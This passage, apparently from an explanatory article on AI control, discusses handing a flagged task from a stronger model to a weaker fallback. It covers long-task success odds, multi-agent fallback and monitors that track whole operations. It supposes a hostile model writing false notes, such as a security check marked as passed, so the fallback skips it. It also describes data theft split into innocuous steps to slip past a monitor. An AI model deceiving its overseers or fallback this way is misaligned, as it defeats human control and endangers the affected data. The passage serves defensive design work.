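How long the fallback stays in charge also matters more in a long task. Suppose the stronger model gets each step right with a probability of 99.9 percent and the weaker one with 99 percent, and a single mistake ruins the task. With 100 steps left, the chances of success are:

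- 90 percent if the stronger model continues
- 90 percent if the weaker model takes over for one step
- 37 percent if the weaker model finishes the task

This favours returning control to the stronger model quickly if the alarm was false, but if that model is hostile, a quick return gives it as many as 99 more chances to do harm. Anthropic's default of keeping the weaker model for the rest of the conversation is cautious, but it could make the results of a long task much worse if a false alarm comes early.

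The fallback may also inherit the stronger model's work. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker model answers the blocked request within the same conversation, which can contain earlier plans, notes and code. Honest notes help the fallback continue, but a hostile model could falsely write that a security check had already passed, and the fallback might then skip it. Going back to the last verified state avoids this problem but means redoing some of the work.

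When a large task involves several agents, only the agent whose request was blocked falls back, and the others continue with Fable 5, according to an Anthropic developer guide quoted by Hyrax (2026). This resembles overriding only the robots in conflict, and it should preserve more of the group's ability than switching every agent. But the agents may depend on one another's work, and Hyrax warns that no overall indicator shows which model each one is running on.

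### Harmless steps that add up

An agent might list a company's customers, compress the list and upload it to an outside server. Each step is common in office work, but together they could be theft. Switching to another model after the upload can't bring the data back, so the monitor has to detect the pattern and act before then.

OpenAI concluded in its system card that the most serious cyber risks are easier to judge from whole operations than from single actions, so it tracks the risk from each account over time. For GPT-5.6, many suspicious requests in a short period can trigger extra checks on everything the account sends. This catches some attacks that a user has split into small parts, but several false alarms can also slow down all of a person's work.

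OpenAI advises developers of agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check every proposed action against the agent's permissions. The system should refuse unauthorised actions, ask a person about unclear or risky ones, and refuse to act if the check isn't available. Checking the complete command also catches harmful combinations that token-level mixing can produce.

Refusing to act is a good fallback only if the task can safely stop where it is. An agent that has shut down a server to update it may need to restart the server before stopping. For such tasks, developers need a short, tested procedure for stopping safely from any point at which the monitor might intervene.
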